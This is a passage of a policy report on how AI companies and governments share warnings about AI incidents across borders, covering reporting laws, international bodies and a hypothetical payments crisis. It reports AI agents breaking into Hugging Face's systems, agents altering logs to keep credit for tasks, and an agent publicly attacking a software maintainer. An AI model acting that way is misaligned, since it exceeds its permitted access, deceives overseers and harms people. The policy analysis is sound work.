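Liability is an obvious fear for companies. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, 15 US state attorneys general told it to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Members of a Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and sued on 16 November.

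Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes a complaint that uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer not to keep count of such incidents. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. According to the state, the company refused to give a full list of incidents and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. What other companies learn from the suit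 will depend on whether the courts penalise OpenAI for the incidents themselves or for withholding information about them.

Companies also have reason to fear leaks. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached Australia's ABC News, and on 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in parliament at a senator's request. The documents show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Parliament has good reasons to demand such papers, but a company that writes to a foreign government at night, with incomplete facts, should expect the press to publish its message within weeks.

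The dispute between Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and the US defence department showed that companies also risk political retaliation. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand.

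That quarrel was about terms of use, and nobody punished Anthropic for reporting an incident. But in an emergency, officials may need help from a company whose business their own department recently tried to ruin. Anthropic still shared some information with the government despite its bad relationship with one department. By December, it and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages.

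### What governments fear

Governments suspect that companies conceal incidents, and that their disclosures make them look better than they are. The German wiki case gives some support to the first suspicion. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. Nolan reports that, after the press had found one, Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

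The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the second suspicion. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, and set the terms. The researchers had a few days at its offices and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did. They could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. METR itself, however, called the arrangement "an excellent precedent". Both views can be right, because the outsiders learned much more than they would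 have from a press release but could not establish what the company knew and when, which is the first thing a government would ask.

Even honest people can pass on a false account. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents in the Hugging Face and wiki incidents with people who lose their usual means of communication in a disaster. He argues that a group can coordinate well, hold accurate beliefs or stay within its authority without doing the other two. Hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face case organised themselves around the belief that an evaluator would read their records to see whether they had solved their tasks legitimately, but no such check existed. One agent asserted that it did and another agreed, but their agreement added no evidence because none of the agents had seen such a check.

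Governments could make the same mistake in the payments failure. The company tells A that a software fault is the cause, A tells C, and C tells the other central banks. By evening B has heard this from several countries, but all of them are repeating what the company said. If the company is wrong, a fast and friendly exchange of messages would still spread its account efficiently.

Simon also argues that whether a party welcomes checks depends on its interests. Some agents made their identities checkable when it helped them to know whom they were dealing with. Some tried to alter the record when an honest one might have lost them credit for a task, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. A company could therefore unknowingly give investigators logs that its own agents had falsified. The log fingerprints described earlier would not help B here, because they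 show only that nobody changed a log after the servers wrote it.

Simon's paper is limited as evidence because he worked from published accounts, the full transcripts are still sealed, and he can't say how often the agents corrected false claims. He also works for Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. But his main argument rests on logic rather than measurement, and he found a similar pattern among people in his earlier research. After the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, official spokespeople corrected none of the rumours, and people were more willing to believe a rumour if it was worded like a military announcement. People may come to believe rumours in the same way if company and government spokespeople stay silent until they are certain.

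### Whose company it is

Foreign governments also worry that a company will serve its home state first, and the cryptography findings show why. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. The companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and that they saw no immediate threat to the public.

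For the US government, this is close to a model of voluntary sharing, because the companies found something dangerous, told the government and kept the details from criminals. The German or Chinese government would see it differently, because the NSA breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and banks everywhere use much the same cryptography. A foreign central bank would want to know about a weakness before an intelligence service could exploit it. The WannaCry attack spread through a flaw that the NSA had known about and kept to itself for years. The companies have a reasonable defence, since sending the details to 190 governments would come close to publishing them, but they could still tell foreign governments which systems to replace without explaining how to break them.

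The dispute with the defence department also affects how foreign governments see American companies. Anthropic's refusal might reassure them that the company is not an arm of the state, but the US government's reaction showed them how much pressure it can put on a company that refuses. In a crisis, foreign governments cannot assume that every company would resist that pressure.

### What companies will tell without a law

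Most warnings in the 2026 cases were voluntary. Supporters of voluntary sharing can point out that a company may report things no legislature has thought to list. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. Mission Local reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents in which their own systems had entered other organisations' networks without permission. Engineers can also speak more freely about near misses if their words will not become evidence. American pilots have reported mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme since 1976, and in return they usually escape penalties for unintentional violations. A company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers write the first message, which takes days and leaves out whatever is uncertain.

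Some voluntary channels already exist. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American AI security institute access to major new models before and after release, and both also work with the British institute. These agreements concern testing more than emergencies, but through them engineers at the companies and in government know one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but governments are not members. The US–China incident channel has no announced role for companies.

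The companies have also published safety policies, which Mengesha's March 2026 paper on the coordination gap finds fairly good at prevention. The policies state which model capabilities trigger stricter safeguards, who decides, and when the company will withhold a model. But the triggers concern the company's own models and treat each hazard separately. The policies do not cover how a company will work with others when prevention fails, for example when a model's cyberattack also disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. The people who need to coordinate would have to discuss how to do so for the first time during the crisis.

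Mengesha thinks the gap is structural, since companies would pay for preparations that mostly benefit others. False alarms also damage a company's credibility, so a company is safer with vague triggers than precise ones. His registry of response plans would reward good plans with, for example, lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. He considers a worldwide version unrealistic while governments and companies mistrust each other and hide what they can do. He would start with national registries and bilateral arrangements, such as one between the United States and Britain, and keep their procedures compatible so others can join later.

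The Medicare case supports Mengesha. A plan that named a duty officer in Canberra could have saved most of the nine days the warning spent inside the Australian government. But his proposal would have made OpenAI write sooner only if the plan had set a deadline and someone had been able to tell that it had passed. He concedes that companies may file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

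### What the laws require

The case for requiring companies to disclose failures starts from the same problem. A company that reports its failures voluntarily risks lawsuits and bad press that its silent competitors avoid, whereas a law exposes them all equally. OpenAI has complained that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and after the attack on Hugging Face it asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also promised a voluntary framework, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought that would not be enough and wanted legislators to make sure the public hears of the next incident, whichever company causes it.

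A small calculation shows what a law can change. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses the same 10 and a further F for the cover-up. With q as the chance of exposure, silence costs q(10 + F) on average, and disclosure is the better choice when

q > 10 / (10 + F).

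If F is 5, the company comes forward only if it thinks the chance of exposure, q, is above 67%. A law that raises F to 30 lowers this threshold to 25%. Confidentiality can lower it nearly as much. If the company loses 4 instead of 10 by reporting in confidence, with F still at 5, it reports when 15q > 4, which means q is above 27%. Supporters of penalties and supporters of protected reporting are therefore proposing different ways to lower the same threshold, and a good law could use both. Neither will achieve much if q is close to zero.

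California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. However, the threshold for reporting is very high. The list of incidents given by Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury and harm from a "catastrophic risk". An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

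An official from California's emergency office told state legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. So 700 agents could break into another company without requiring a report under the law that California had passed to learn about such events. The payments failure might not qualify on Friday either, because nobody has died and nobody yet knows whether the damage will reach $1 billion. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all. The emergency office answered that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable point, since an office that received thousands of minor reports could miss the serious one. But if the threshold depends on damage already done, reports will usually arrive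 too late to help prevent that damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the limit to 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. If disclosure would cost a company $100 million, the fine alone would give it a reason to disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 99%. But a company caught breaking the law would probably lose more in court and in reputation than it paid in fines.

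In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The limits Nolan gives, 15 days or two for the most severe incidents, come from a code of practice that OpenAI and other companies have signed. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law produced an early warning or OpenAI filed the report after Reuters called. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If it had, that would be some of the best evidence available that legal duties to report work.

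### Who would tell a foreign government

None of these arrangements requires a company to warn an affected government outside its own jurisdiction.

| Arrangement | Time limit | Who receives the report | Must an affected foreign government hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State emergency office | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State regulator | No |
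| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only member states, where appropriate |
| Agreements with AI security institutes | No general limit | The institute that signed | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | No public limit | Member companies | No |

The EU comes closest to sharing reports across borders, because one report can reach the authorities of 27 countries. Under SB 53, California may pass a report on to the federal government, which could then share it through a diplomatic channel. A warning about an American model would therefore go through the California and federal governments before reaching the Chinese government, and neither has a deadline for forwarding it. California also publishes an annual summary, but it is anonymous, and the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the state to omit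 anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. A foreign government would therefore have trouble recognising an incident that involved it.

If the American deadlines had applied to the Medicare incident, counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Either report would have gone to a state office in the United States, and OpenAI could still have chosen when to write to the Australian government.

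An affected government can instead impose its own reporting duty, and Australia plans to do so. After the prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the Medicare incident in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the government announced on 10 November that it would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). It also wants "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review recommended that officials consider time limits for reporting, but none of its 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, sets a rule or a starting date (EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026)). The duty does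 not exist yet, and legislation is due in 2027.

Such a law gives Australia a claim on the company that does not depend on Washington. OpenAI has customers in Australia and would lose business by defying its regulator. A small country that the company could leave at little loss has less leverage, and China has almost none over OpenAI, which does not offer its services there. If many countries pass such laws, a company might have to file dozens of different reports in the first three days of an incident, while the engineers who understand it are still trying to stop it. A common form would help, if governments could agree on one.

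### What a legal duty does to trust

In the assurance game, B needs to see at least a two-thirds chance that A will disclose. For that to happen, A must be willing to share and must also know something. Say B thinks A would share what it knows 75% of the time, but that A's company tells A about an incident in time only 60% of the time. B's estimate is then

p = 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45,

and B withholds. If a reporting law raises the second figure to 95%, p becomes 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71, and B discloses. A's government is no more trustworthy than before, but B now has less reason to worry about the company. If B puts A's willingness at only 60%, though, no reporting law in A can help, because p cannot exceed 0.60 even when the company reports every time.

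So a legal duty can reduce the need for trust between a company and its own government, provided that somebody can check whether the company complies. Subpoenas and audits help with this, as do outsiders like the Nightingale Collective, who make exposure more likely. Without such checks, the government still has to trust the company to report what only the company can see. Even with a legal duty, a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, as OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face. For a foreign government, the law mostly changes whom it has to trust. B no longer has to trust the company to report, but it has to trust A's regulator to understand the report and A's government to send it on.

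A reporting duty can also reduce trust elsewhere. One Microsoft programme gives security companies early details of flaws in its software, so that they can protect their customers as soon as the flaws become public. A 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. In July 2025, hackers broke into organisations around the world through Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Microsoft blamed groups linked to the Chinese state. The company investigated whether the early details had leaked, but no public evidence has established whether they did.

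That August, Microsoft said it had stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, where the law makes them report vulnerabilities to their governments. Those companies now get a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix. The Chinese regulation gave Beijing better information from its own companies, but it also led Microsoft to share less with them. Their customers, including businesses with no part in the dispute, now have less time to prepare for an attack.

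## Whether international organisations can act as intermediaries in an AI crisis

Microsoft might be more willing to share its sample attack code with an international organisation that could keep it secret and that both Washington and Beijing accepted. Seven bodies, one still being set up, could try to act as intermediaries in an AI crisis. To succeed, a body needs access to the facts, people who understand them, the speed to act within hours, a mandate, and acceptance by the rival governments and the companies. None of the seven meets all five requirements, and none was designed for AI emergencies.

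### The United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity (UN News, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*). Its first report, published on 1 July 2026, warns that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

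In an emergency, the panel could suggest experts or publish a short brief on how payment agents fail. It can't demand a company's logs, and it has no duty officer to take calls. Its mandate covers only civilian uses of AI, so it could not have looked into the report about the Chinese cargo ship. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

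Scientific bodies of this kind are open to political pressure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, compares a possible assessment body for AI with the UN's climate panel, which works by consensus. Governments that preferred low risk estimates have been able to press for them, and the climate panel's reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. In a crisis, governments could apply the same pressure to a single sentence about whether a failure was an accident.

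The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for governments to discuss the subject. It can help countries agree on terms, but it cannot manage an emergency, because its next session is in May 2027 and it has no mandate to meet after that. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the UN invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups were more concerned with safety. Chatham House suggests using the Dialogue for informal talks on draft crisis agreements.

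The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has permanent staff, so it is better placed to act. Chatham House thinks the office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty, because an organisation can use its own procedures when a crisis falls within its mandate. During the payments failure, the office could contact every government's mission in New York and circulate what A, B and C had each confirmed. It could not inspect a data centre or order a company to do anything, and it would have few engineers to interpret a log. The UN Secretariat has also been cutting posts to save money, so this is a bad time to ask for staff to cover nights. Still, a small country that belongs to none of the groups of richer countries would have a right to be on the office's contact list.

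### What Washington and Beijing wanted that summer

The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Trump administration had shown a similar preference for voluntary arrangements at home. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Participants at the G7 summit in France that month also discussed incident sharing, and the heads of leading AI companies joined the leaders for lunch.

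In public, China took the opposite line and presented itself as a partner that would help other countries build their own AI. It promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025 and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, none of them Western and few of them African. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which some experts said the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

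Chinese officials describe the new organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation and have not announced any emergency role for it. It could perhaps send its members engineers or pass on warnings from Chinese developers. But an American company would be very unlikely to send it logs, and without logs it could not check an American account of an incident.

The same experts doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download and the reporting of systemic risk in finance. The two countries agreed on a bilateral incident channel that month, but the published texts give no international organisation a role in it.

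### Smaller groups with better access

The OECD runs a monitor that collects and classifies news reports of AI incidents, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting incidents. By the monitor's count, recorded incidents and hazards rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, though some of the increase may reflect greater press interest. During a crisis, the monitor could show whether something similar had happened elsewhere. However, it would not include an incident until journalists had published a story about it, and the main incident databases depend heavily on the English-language press.

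At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that "trust is built through inclusion and on the basis of objective evidence". According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical infrastructure for the safety of advanced AI. Participants also raised the possibility of an international AI incident response centre. So far, 25 organisations in nine countries have filed voluntary reports under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima process. These reports describe how companies manage risks in general, so they do not provide warnings. China is not an OECD member and could object to a response centre run by the OECD for that reason alone.

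The international network of AI security institutes has more engineers with the relevant skills. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects the members' main work, which is testing models and comparing methods. In an emergency they could help one another read logs or reproduce a fault. The network has no mandate to run a response and no authority over companies, and China was not among its founders.

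The American member has good access to companies. Tanner and colleagues note that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the June executive order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in the lead on early access, and the institute's parent agency has only a consultative role. A British engineer who called the American institute during a crisis might therefore reach someone who knew the model well but had no part in the decisions.

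The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has the most useful membership for responding to a payments failure. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes. In 2025 the FSB finished a common format for financial firms to report operational incidents. Its members could compare failed payments within hours and agree on advice to banks. They could not order an AI company to release its logs, and the FSB would have no reason to get involved if AI agents had disrupted hospitals instead of payments.

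The US Treasury is a member of the FSB. The Treasury secretary also proposed the incident channel with China, and the new cybersecurity clearinghouse is under his department. Treasury staff could in principle pass a warning from one of these three arrangements to the others, provided that someone has the job of doing so.

The ratings below are judgements, and the entries on speed are the least certain because none of these bodies has handled an AI crisis.

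| Body | Access to facts | Technical skill | Speed | Emergency mandate | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Mostly published evidence | High | Months | None | Broad, but the US voted against |
| Global Dialogue | None of its own | Mixed | Next meets in May 2027 | None | Broad, with the US at working level |
| UN digital office | What governments send it | Limited | Days | None specific to AI | Broad, but untested with companies |
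| OECD | News and voluntary reports | Good at classifying incidents | Days | None | China is outside |
| Institute network | Some members have company agreements | High | Hours, among members | None | China is outside |
| FSB | Central banks' data | High in finance, lower in AI | Hours | Finance only | Both rivals are members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None announced | No Western signatories |

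### Eight questions for deciding who to tell

A body that receives reports also has to decide which ones concern other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a flowchart for this decision, based on eight criteria chosen from 27 candidates. Each incident has one of three outcomes: "discard" (it needs no international action), "alert" (other countries are informed or offered help) or "escalate" (an international response is mobilised).

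| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can control its system? | If any is true, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, add up the harm from all of them |
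| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has harm crossed borders, or is it spreading in a way that other countries must help to contain? | If so, escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert, otherwise discard |

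The immediate triggers in step 3 apply before anyone has confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but never find out what the thief did with them, so a rule that applied only after injuries could fail to cover the theft.

Step 4 counts incidents as related if they occur within about 30 days of each other and share a technical component, within 60 days and share a type of use, or within 90 days and involve the same behaviour in different companies' models. A single company can reliably check only the first kind of link. Gomez and colleagues conclude that checking the other two requires a central body with data from many companies, and no such body exists.

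In the payments failure, the flowchart's result depends on who uses it. At 09:00, A's company knows that its agents are sending contradictory instructions to customers abroad. Suppose it can switch the agents off but hesitates because thousands of businesses depend on them. Step 3 does not apply, and the company knows of no related incidents or unpaid wages. At step 6 it finds that the fault is still spreading across borders, but that it can contain the fault from home and banks can reverse most of the payments, so the result is an alert.

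At 11:00 the central banks of B and C each see payments fail. Anyone with both banks' reports and the company's could confirm harm in two countries, which calls for escalation. But B's central bank sees damage only in B and can't answer even step 1 with confidence. The proposal keeps an uncertain case open while investigators gather evidence. The incident would therefore qualify for escalation before noon, but none of the three parties could know this without the others' data.

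### How the flowchart did on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents, chosen to cover different kinds of risk and some awkward cases.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
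| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of serious psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposed about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
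| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for distinct events with a clear cause, such as the espionage, and badly for harm that builds up across many people. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category, even though regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into the images. Both cases escalated because they crossed borders. The paper is not quite consistent about this, since elsewhere it says the severity step caught the images once the team added up the harm.

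The proposal is also inconsistent about military cases. Its stated scope excludes no domain, but the Israeli case was discarded in the test because it was military. The researchers themselves ask whether such cases should at least be recorded or referred to another body. The question matters for any intermediary between the United States and China, because the closest known call between the two countries so far involved an AI error in a military intelligence report.

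Nobody had established before the test which of the ten incidents deserved an international response, so the results show where the flowchart's questions are hard to answer but don't measure how often the flowchart is right. The researchers also had time to look things up. Two officials with 20 minutes and half the facts would probably disagree more often than the researchers did.

The most common obstacle was missing data, because developers held the records the team needed for nearly every case. The flowchart also begins only after somebody has detected an incident, so it would not have helped OpenAI in early July 2026, when the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

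### Borrowing the WHO's emergency committee

A more ambitious proposal comes from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its paper *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (November 2025, circulated again as a preprint in November 2026) proposes procedures with which several countries could quickly suspend dangerous experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. It cites the WHO's emergency committee as a precedent.

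The proposal would match the level of the talks to the risk. Technical experts would handle routine matters, and specialist international organisations would deal with risks in their own fields. Risks to whole systems would go to national representatives and, if necessary, to senior leaders. The talks would take place within existing UN mechanisms. As a later step, the World Internet Conference suggests exploring a new platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built on the UN digital office and other UN bodies.

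The WHO's emergency committee consists of outside experts who advise the director-general on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The director-general makes the decision and issues recommendations, but governments can ignore them, and the WHO cannot ground aircraft. A body that could halt a company's model or freeze money would need much greater powers, which the United States has shown no sign of granting to anyone.

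A closer copy of the WHO's committee might be more realistic. Independent engineers could review the evidence from A, B and C and advise whether the payments failure was an international emergency, so that neither rival had to declare one. They would have to work much faster than the WHO's committee, which met on 22 and 23 January 2020, could not agree, and recommended declaring an emergency only on 30 January. An AI committee would need members on call and permission to advise before the evidence was complete. A declaration might also lead governments to panic and ban A's company, much as WHO declarations may have encouraged border closures.

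Another difficulty is that the US government could easily dismiss the proposal as China's. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work together, but the contributors include Alibaba and Tencent and no leading American AI company. Independent committees would still be a reasonable idea, whoever suggested them.

The August 2026 planning study by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support to less ambitious coordination, which they call "the first thing to fix". They asked which government capabilities would be worth having under several strategies. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under all but one of the strategies, which counted only capabilities likely to decide the outcome. Under that strategy, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system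 already in use. Coordination seems to help in most crises but decide the outcome of few, although the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

The study recommends two steps that need few resources. Governments should choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and they should check which contacts they have at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. The allied regulators would not include B's. However, the researchers note that lists of crisis scenarios are easy to share because they contain no secret intelligence. They meant sharing with allies, but A could also give such a list to B.

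### The payments failure at one hour, one day and three days

One hour into the crisis, at 09:00 on Friday, the warning has not left A's company. The OECD's monitor has nothing to collect, and the central banks on the FSB have not noticed a problem. The best hope is A's AI security institute, if the company has a testing agreement with it and an engineer decides to call. The company's lawyers may stop her because they fear lawsuits. If she calls, the institute can understand the problem, but it has no clear authority to warn another country.

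A's institute might call its counterpart in C anyway, since the two have tested models together. B is outside the network, so it gets no warning unless A's government uses a bilateral channel. At this stage the lack of a mandate does as much damage as mistrust, because an official at the institute who is willing to warn B has no permission to do so.

By early afternoon, the central banks of B and C have reported failures to each other on a call that the FSB may have arranged. They now know that the problem is international, but they don't know the cause because no AI company is on the call. The FSB could ask A's finance ministry to get the AI company's engineers to join. That request would be more useful than anything else an international body did that day.

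By 08:00 on Saturday, one day into the crisis, the company has switched off the agents. Engineers from A and C have read the logs and found a software fault. The OECD's monitor has collected many articles, some of them wrong. The UN digital office can circulate a statement, but its staff can only repeat what A has told them.

B receives the engineers' findings but doubts them, because everyone who has seen the logs works for A or A's ally. The main problem here is B's lack of trust. The FSB cannot solve it, because its members' expertise is in banking and they have no right to inspect the company's servers. An independent committee could try, if one existed, but it would need A's permission to see the original records, because otherwise it would have only the same edited copy as B.

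By Monday morning, three days into the crisis, the urgent work is to separate real payments from false ones before the banks open. The FSB's members can agree on a common format for the records and ask banks not to penalise firms that missed a payment. Countries outside the FSB need the same help because their banks used the same agents. The FSB could reach many of these countries through its regional groups, and the UN digital office could reach the rest. Both lack the engineers and translators they would need, and a few dozen qualified people would help more at this point than another declaration.

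| Time | Where the report stalls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 Friday | With the company's lawyers | The company's fear of lawsuits, and no duty to warn other countries |
| 10:00 Friday | At A's security institute | Mandate to warn B |
| Friday afternoon | On the central banks' call | Access to the company's logs |
| 08:00 Saturday | In B, which has the findings but does not believe them | Trust |
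| 08:00 Monday | With countries that belong to few of these bodies | Staff and money |

A rough calculation shows why it matters which gap governments close. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company tells A's institute in time, a 50% chance that the institute has the authority and staff to pass the warning on, and a 75% chance that A's government agrees to inform B. The chance that B gets the warning is

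0.60 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.225.

If better relations raise the last figure to 95%, the chance of a warning rises to about 29%. If a clear mandate and a night shift raise the middle figure to 95% instead, the chance of a warning rises to about 43%. Better relations alone could not raise the chance above 30% in this example, because the other two steps would still fail too often. The numbers are invented, and another pair of countries might have a good duty desk but a government that refuses to use it.

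### Whether a narrow role is achievable

Sceptics have good evidence from inside the UN. In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

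Unanimous agreement is more likely in a small group of governments than in a large one. If each of 193 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. For 24 governments, it would be about 79%. In practice, governments influence one another, and the General Assembly can also decide by majority, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. But a majority cannot make the United States or China hand over information, and most of the companies that matter are in those two countries.

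International bodies depend on their members for money and facts, so a government that wants to hide an incident can withhold both. None of these bodies can compel a company to open its logs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes avoiding some of this dependence with an information sharing and analysis centre, which it describes as a neutral repository for information about risks. Companies in one industry use such centres to exchange warnings, as banks have done for years. However, a centre that AI companies paid for and ran might be slow to pass on a warning that embarrassed its largest member.

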